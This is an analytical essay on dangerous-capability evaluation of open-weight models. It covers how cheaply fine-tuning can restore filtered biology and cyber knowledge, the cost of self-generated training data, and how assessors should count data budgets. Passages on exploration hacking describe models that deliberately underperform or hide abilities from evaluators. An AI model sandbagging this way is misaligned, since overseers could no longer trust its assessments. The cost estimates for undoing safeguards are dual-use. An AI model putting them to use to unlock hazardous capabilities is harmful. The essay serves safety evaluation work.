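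Still, 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to undo the filtering would cost less than $100. They assume that the adversary already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model. The main obstacle is therefore getting the documents, and an adversary who can copy published papers can do this without help from the experts who wrote them.

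Maiwald and colleagues found something similar in protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins' properties, but fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with three billion weights, the fine-tuning cost up to about $80 in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it could be higher for the much larger language models that developers now release.

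When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, so an adversary may not need to train the facts back in.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding synthetic documents full of false information about biological threats, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect the documents made the models more attentive to biology and better at exploiting clues in the multiple-choice questions. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. An assessor who trains a model on synthetic biology text could therefore see a higher score even if the model has learned no correct facts.

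OpenAI tried a milder form of filtering on gpt-oss, removing some hazardous text and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biology data had not been reduced, and found no clear difference in their biology scores. They suggest that an adversary might not gain much by simply training gpt-oss on more biology, although they didn't test this.

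Halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject, because most facts appear more than once. If each document has a 50% chance of being removed, a fact that appears in ten documents will disappear only about one time in a thousand. The gpt-oss result is therefore weak evidence about the stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge even harder to restore through fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained a model with one billion weights to suppress medical knowledge during its original training. To match an unfiltered model's performance on medical text, this model needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained with filtering alone.

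Filtering may work less well in cybersecurity. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks before release, but kept the model's general coding skills. An adversary could train the model on capture-the-flag challenges, and it might work out much of what it needs by practising on them. No comparable automatic exercise would reveal the result of a biological experiment that the developer had removed from the training data. The filtering could still help if the practice took a lot of computing, but this would have to be tested.

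### What has overtaken the 2025 scores

Open-weight models have improved greatly at cybersecurity since the gpt-oss study. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models the institute had tested were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model was Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

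GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11 of 32 in a simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI estimates that the full attack would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's study used similar but not identical networks, so the scores can't be compared directly, but no model in that study completed one without hints. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of multi-step challenges but solved none of them.

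Generating examples of such long tasks can be expensive even when checking them is cheap. UK AISI put the cost of one full-length GLM-5.2 run at about $46. If a model succeeded one time in twenty, each successful example would cost around $920, nearly all of it for generation. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, cost $1.19 per run.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's security capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its newer model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because of the model's ability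 to find and exploit security flaws.

Closed models are also now much better than o3 at biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's latest model on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with about 22% for experts. Wallace and colleagues had used a text-only part of the same test. The new score excludes refused questions and comes from a version without some of its safeguards, so an ordinary user wouldn't get the same results. It still shows that an assessor repeating the 2025 study could use a much stronger teacher to write examples about faulty experiments. But experts wrote the test's answers, so a high score doesn't show that the teacher could reliably judge protocols that nobody has tried.

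The 2026 assessments of GLM-5.2 also leave out the adversarial fine-tuning that made the gpt-oss study unusual. CAISI didn't test a version with its built-in refusals removed, and UK AISI says it made no special effort to improve the open models' performance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. For GLM-5.2, that could include training on automatically checked security challenges, which an adversary could get without recruiting an expert. The model's published scores are therefore probably a lower bound on what such an adversary could achieve.

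## Should an assessment treat the model's own outputs as free data?

An adversary who downloads an open-weight model can have it attempt thousands of security challenges and then train it on the attempts that worked. This training set may be as large as one that would take specialists months to write. An assessor who has limited the adversary to a few hundred training examples has to decide whether the model's own outputs count toward that limit.

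### What the budget would count

Under the *free-data proposal*, a data budget would count only what the adversary has to obtain from outside the target model. This includes expert demonstrations, a teacher model's answers, the questions themselves, answer keys, test suites, reference documents and human verdicts on the model's attempts. Generating the target model's own outputs would use compute but would not count toward the data budget.

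An assessor could apply the proposal by setting three limits. Suppose a training run uses an amount $x$ of outside data, $h$ hours of skilled work and computing worth $c$. The run is within the adversary's reach if

$$x \le X, \qquad h \le H, \qquad c \le C,$$

where $X$, $H$ and $C$ are the amounts that the assessor assumes the adversary has. Ten thousand self-written solutions increase $c$ by the cost of generating them and leave $x$ unchanged. If an expert then marks the solutions right or wrong, the marking increases both $h$ and $x$.

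The proposal fits an adversary who holds the weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them. It fits a customer of a fine-tuning service less well, because the developer can cut off access.

### Why counting examples can mislead

Two adversaries could have the same model, questions and 100 expert demonstrations, while only one also has 10,000 answers that the model wrote to those questions. The other could produce equivalent answers by running the model, so the only difference between them is the cost of computing. A budget that counts examples would still record 10,100 for the adversary with the answers and 100 for the other.

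In Apple's work on self-distillation, Zhang and colleagues raised a model's score on programming problems by 12.9 points using about 10,000 solutions that the model had written and nobody had checked. An assessor who treated the need for 10,000 solutions as a barrier might wrongly conclude that only someone with a large team of programmers could get the same improvement.

Donoway and colleagues propose counting bits instead of examples. This removes part of this error, because a large set of ordinary answers the model wrote itself would add little to the total. But the total doesn't show where the data came from, so an assessor would still have to record the source.

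*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a kind of elicitation called *human-bounding*. A red team (the people who play the adversary in a test) stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and its results serve as an upper limit on what those people could achieve. The limit depends on the red team having more labour and skill than they do. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably be more skilled.

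Suppose, though, that the contractors may use only 200 human-written examples, while a lone terrorist could train the model on 10,000 of its own checked answers. The terrorist might get more out of the model than the contractors did, and the contractors' result would no longer be an upper limit. Giving the contractors too much data doesn't cause this problem, though it can set the limit so high that the developer learns very little from it.

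Human examples may also suit a model poorly. Redwood Research notes that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model trained to imitate people might therefore do worse than one that uses methods suited to it. Redwood adds that human demonstrations are expensive, and that an assessor who can afford only a handful may fail to bring out an ability. If the model has some successful attempts of its own, training on those avoids both problems.

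### What 1,000 examples would cost

The table compares four ways to obtain 1,000 training examples. The prices are illustrative, except for the teacher's $0.13 per example, which Shen and colleagues reported for coding examples from an open-weight model on rented processors. An expert earns $100 an hour and takes five hours to write a demonstration or half an hour to check an attempt. The target model is right 5% of the time, so it needs 20,000 attempts at $0.01 each. An automatic check takes 100 expert hours to build and then costs $0.001 per attempt. In this example, neither kind of check makes mistakes.

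| Source of the examples | Expert hours | Writing or generation | Checking | Teacher access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written | 5,000 | $500,000 | None | None | $500,000 |
| Self-generated, automatic check | 100 | $200 | $10,020 | None | $10,220 |
| Self-generated, expert check | 10,000 | $200 | $1,000,000 | None | $1,000,200 |
| Distilled, unchecked | 0 | $130 | None | Open weights | $130 |

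Self-generated data costs about one-fiftieth as much as expert-written data if the check is automatic, and twice as much if an expert does the checking. If a suitable test suite has already been published, automatically checked data costs only $220. The cost of expert-checked data depends heavily on the model's success rate. At 50%, the expert would read 2,000 attempts instead of 20,000, and the total would fall to about $100,000.

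The distilled set seems cheap partly because nobody has checked its answers. If the teacher is right half the time, an adversary who wants 1,000 correct examples needs 2,000 answers, which cost $260. An expert would then need 1,000 hours to check them, which adds $100,000. That is still a tenth of the cost of having an expert check the target model's attempts. In a field without automatic checks, a good teacher is therefore valuable mainly because it leaves the expert fewer wrong answers to read.

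Training on the examples costs about the same in all four cases. At the $0.06 per example that Shen and colleagues reported, training would add $60.

### Questions and engineering

The table leaves out the cost of writing questions, which can be the largest expense. If an expert needs half an hour for each one, 1,000 questions take 500 hours and cost $50,000, about five times as much as everything else in the automatic route. The objection that self-generated data isn't free is therefore correct about the training run as a whole, but the proposal already includes the cost of questions because they come from outside the model. In cybersecurity, an adversary could take many questions from public competitions, while an obscure area of biology might have no such collection.

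Someone also has to run the model, operate the filter, start the training and notice when the training goes wrong. This work belongs in $h$. An adversary with 1,000 expert demonstrations would need an engineer too, so only the extra work of generating and filtering data should count against the self-generated route. Redwood Research makes a related point about published methods, which are available to both the red team and the adversary.

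Computing can also be expensive. Lee and Liang's self-checking method used up to 8.9 million model calls for its mathematics questions, which would cost $89,000 at one cent per call. An assessor who left $C$ unlimited would not count that expense as an obstacle.

### What comes in through the filter

A filter brings in outside information, so a set of filtered answers is no longer purely the model's own work. We can put a rough limit on how much information that is. When a filter accepts 5% of attempts, its verdict on a single attempt carries on average at most

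$$-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

All 20,000 verdicts in the worked case therefore carry at most about 5,700 bits, or roughly 700 characters of plain text. The expert-written set would fill 1,000 pages if each demonstration were a page long. Most of the content of the filtered examples must have come from the model and the questions.

A small amount of information can still be decisive. The four-digit lock code from the earlier example contains only about 13 bits, but the model can't identify it without testing guesses on the real lock. An assessor who treated the successful guess as free data would have missed the need for access to the lock, which was the only thing the adversary needed from outside.

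An assessment should treat the model's outputs as free but count the effort needed to check them. For an automatic check, it should count the effort of building or obtaining the check once, because the same test suite can be used on 20,000 attempts or two million. That effort will be close to zero if the check is a public program. Expert verdicts should be counted each time, because each one takes another half hour.

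### When practice creates an ability

Someone might accept free data for elicitation but object that self-training can also teach a model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method doesn't settle whether a capability was elicited or created. Supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach behaviour the model wouldn't have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour already within reach, especially if the training keeps the model close to its starting point.

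Comparing the models' success rates over many attempts can help an assessor tell a new ability from one that was there from the start, but the answer doesn't change who can get the data. If an adversary can create a new ability using only the weights, public questions and affordable computing, the assessment should include it. Whoever decides whether to release the model needs to know what others could train it to do, and an ability that took practice could do just as much harm as one the model already had.

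The objection does undermine the common inference that a model already had an ability if it needed little data to show it, because that inference fails when the model's own outputs count as free. A model that knows the rules of chess could play itself millions of times and become much stronger with almost no outside data. The barrier would then be computing power, and a report that gave only the data budget would omit it.

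### When the model holds back

Self-generated data is limited by the quality of the model's attempts. If the model deliberately performs below its ability, it may produce no successful attempts to train on, and the assessor may conclude that it lacks the ability. Redwood Research discusses a version of this called *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids promising strategies during reinforcement learning so that training never rewards them.

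Redwood thinks that people could often counter it by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model carries it out. An assessor could automate this by training one model to propose strategies and another to verify that the target model follows them properly. If the results were still suspiciously poor, a person would write better actions for the model to learn from. These remedies all use outside help, so an assessor who uses them should count that help among the resources the assessment used.

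Redwood, drawing on an argument by Fabien Roger, warns that training on expert demonstrations can also fail, because a model may recognise whether it wrote a piece of text. It could then imitate the expert's text during training but perform poorly again when it writes its own answers in the test. One proposed remedy is to insert human-written passages into the model's text at irregular points, so that it can't predict which kind comes next. Training on the model's own successful attempts might also help, since they resemble what it will write in the test, but this only works if it sometimes succeeds.

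The choice of tasks matters too. In one of Redwood's examples, an assessor has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on a test task, such as secretly cooperating with another AI system, training won't stop it from holding back there. Generating more answers to the five training tasks wouldn't necessarily fix this.

A high score after self-training is therefore good evidence of what an adversary could achieve, but a low score is much weaker evidence of safety. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few mediocre demonstrations were often enough for reinforcement learning to start from, so an assessor who sees no improvement should at least add a few and try again.

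### How realistic the adversary should be

A test with unlimited attempts, a perfect check and a team of excellent engineers may simulate an adversary who doesn't exist. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that organisations may be unable to accurately simulate a malicious actor's resources, time, infrastructure and niche expertise. It also points out that causing harm often takes physical infrastructure or a way of distributing a weapon, and a model's score doesn't measure whether the adversary has these.

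Self-generated data is usually not the reason a test is unrealistic. With a public test suite, the 1,000 examples in the worked case cost $220. OpenAI's gpt-oss study makes a much stronger assumption, a computing budget of millions of dollars. An assessor can describe a weaker adversary by lowering $C$ and $H$ while still treating the model's outputs as free.

METR made a similar request of OpenAI during its review of that study. One of its urgent recommendations was to clarify the assumptions about computing, machine-learning expertise and access to data for actors with few resources. OpenAI's published answer was that the adversary can collect specialised data, but Wallace and colleagues don't state how many examples or which ones the adversary could have generated.

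METR also gives an example that was outside the scope of its review. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own work and then publish the new weights. An adversary who downloaded them would benefit from the start-up's data without paying for it. A data budget therefore depends on what others have released and can become out of date.

Redwood Research raises the same difficulty about methods. It doubts that a developer could build a red team to match the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep finding better ways to train open models. An assumption that seems too generous to the adversary at release may therefore seem ordinary a year later. If the weights stay on secure servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond to the results. After publishing the weights, it can still repeat the test, but it can't take back the copies.

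### Four ways to keep the account

An assessor could count every example as data used, count none, count only outside inputs, or report results under several data conditions. The table applies the first three rules to the 1,000 examples. It omits the 1,000 questions that all four routes also need. Under the outside-inputs rule, an assessor would add these to each entry in that row.

| Rule | Expert-written | Self-generated, automatic check | Self-generated, expert check | Distilled |
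|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge every example | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Charge none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge only outside inputs | 1,000 demonstrations | 1 test suite | 20,000 verdicts | 1,000 teacher answers |

Counting every example as a cost is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, because anyone with the training set can count the examples. But it treats a set that costs $220 the same as one of the same size that costs $500,000. This makes the cheap set look like a high barrier and leads assessors to underestimate risk.

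Treating all data as free has the opposite fault. It lets the assessor use every expert and internal model the developer has, including some that no adversary could get. The result can still be useful, because if a model stays well below a dangerous level even with all that help, less generous assumptions probably won't change the conclusion. But if the model passes that level, the assessor can't tell whether an ordinary adversary could get it that far.

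Counting only outside inputs distinguishes the four routes, but those inputs have no common unit. Money is a poor substitute because a few hours with a particular virologist may be unavailable at any price. The teacher's answers cost $130 if its weights are public, but an outsider couldn't buy them at all if the teacher is an unreleased internal model. The rule also allows convenient judgments, such as calling a test suite public because a determined person might find it.

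Reporting several conditions avoids having to choose one adversary. The following scores are invented to show how it would work for two models.

| Training condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Own answers to public questions, no outside check | 14% | 11% |
| Own answers, public automatic check | 42% | 13% |
| 1,000 expert demonstrations | 45% | 45% |

An assessor who set no limit on training data would report 45% for both models. One who counted every example and allowed only 100 might report close to 10% for both. Yet the models present very different risks, because almost anyone who can run the training could bring Model A to 42%, while raising Model B far above its starting score takes experts.

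The obvious drawback is having to run several training experiments. An assessor could reduce the number by starting with the most generous condition, which should combine all the available sources. If the model stays far below the dangerous level, the narrower conditions may be unnecessary. If it doesn't, removing one source at a time will show which sources the result depends on. Expert demonstrations alone wouldn't be a safe starting point, since Greenblatt and colleagues found a task on which reference answers never brought out the model's full ability.

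Counting outside inputs works well with reporting several conditions, because the count shows what each training run took from outside and the separate results show how much difference it made. The model's own outputs would not be counted in any condition, but the assessment would report the computing used to produce them.

### The case of Claude 3

In its 2024 assessment of Claude 3's capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The source of this data matters even though nobody outside the company wrote it. This was distillation from an older model, so the demonstrations weren't the target model's own outputs.

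Greenblatt and colleagues criticised this choice based on their experiments with password-locked models. Training these models on a weaker model's answers often left much of their hidden ability unrecovered. They think the locked models still outscored the weaker model because they couldn't fully copy its mistakes.

Suppose Claude 3 scored 20% on a task but could have reached 60%, and the earlier Claude scored 35%. Training on the earlier model's answers might raise Claude 3's score to 40%. The assessors would see the score double and could easily believe that their elicitation had worked, even though a third of the model's ability was still hidden.

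Claude 3's own answers might have been better training data than the earlier Claude's if there was a way to check them. At a success rate of 20%, the model would need five attempts on average for each correct answer, and a reliable filter would produce a training set that was almost entirely correct. Filtering was more realistic for hacking challenges, where a program can verify success, than for weapons biology. Without it, only 20% of the model's own answers would have been correct, and the earlier Claude would have been the better source.

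The criticism is an argument by analogy. Greenblatt and colleagues used much smaller models with abilities they had deliberately hidden, and the difference between two versions of Claude may have been smaller than the one they studied. The criticism would also be weaker if Anthropic had kept only the correct demonstrations. Still, the result is a good reason for assessors to compare an older model's answers with the target model's own before relying on either.

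### What the official texts require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to an answer. It requires assessors to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors. Anyone who holds a model's weights can generate data with it, so a natural reading is that assessors must be willing to do the same. But the code's appendix on evaluations never mentions self-generated data and doesn't explain how to count training examples from any source.

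Other parts of the same appendix affect the question indirectly. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the field, which a member might demonstrate with a PhD or three years of relevant work. They must also have enough computing power, and the code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Such a team can check a model's answers far better than a novice could, so if its members filter the training data themselves, the result may reflect expertise that the imagined adversary lacks. The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which would be difficult without a record of where the training data came from.

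CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's obligations are binding. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena argues that companies can still make choices, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The rule for counting data would be a good candidate for this classification.

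Companies' assessments are already difficult to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have considerable discretion and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers have disclosed about elicitation with what the code requires. That requirement mentions fine-tuning as an example, but a company could report that it had fine-tuned a model without revealing whether the training examples came from experts, a teacher model or the model itself.

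American guidance leaves the same gap. The second draft of guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was housed at the standards agency NIST, covers models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, and it concerns the additional risk that a model creates. Both ideas suggest that assessors should consider data an adversary can generate themselves. However, the draft's discussion of how hard it is to imitate malicious actors doesn't distinguish that data from data they would have to obtain elsewhere.

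Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in a passage that METR quotes, the decision that a model has reached a threshold depends on test results and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Wallace and colleagues describe the High threshold for biology as meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological threats. Neither passage specifies whether a novice who trains a model on its own outputs still counts as a novice, or how much training data a novice might have.

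METR (2025) has also drafted a sample safety framework, based partly on the European code. It calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, so that developers don't underestimate their models, and for appropriate safety margins. A margin could in principle cover the effect of self-generated data without an extra training run, but it is hard to decide how large the margin should be. The models in Apple's study gained between 2.1 and 12.9 points from almost the same procedure, so a margin of five points would have been more than enough for some and far too small for the largest gain.

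Britain's AI Security Institute already uses elicitation experiments to model threat actors, and its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. Reporting several data conditions would extend that practice. For each training run, an assessor would need to record the source of the questions, the number of attempts, the share that passed the check, how the check worked, the expert hours, any teacher model and the computing cost. The assessor should also note which of these an outsider could obtain.

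Publishing all of this could help an adversary repeat the training. Wallace and colleagues considered that risk and released only a general description of their methods. A developer could also publish a general description and give the full record to a regulator, which in Europe now has the power to ask for it.
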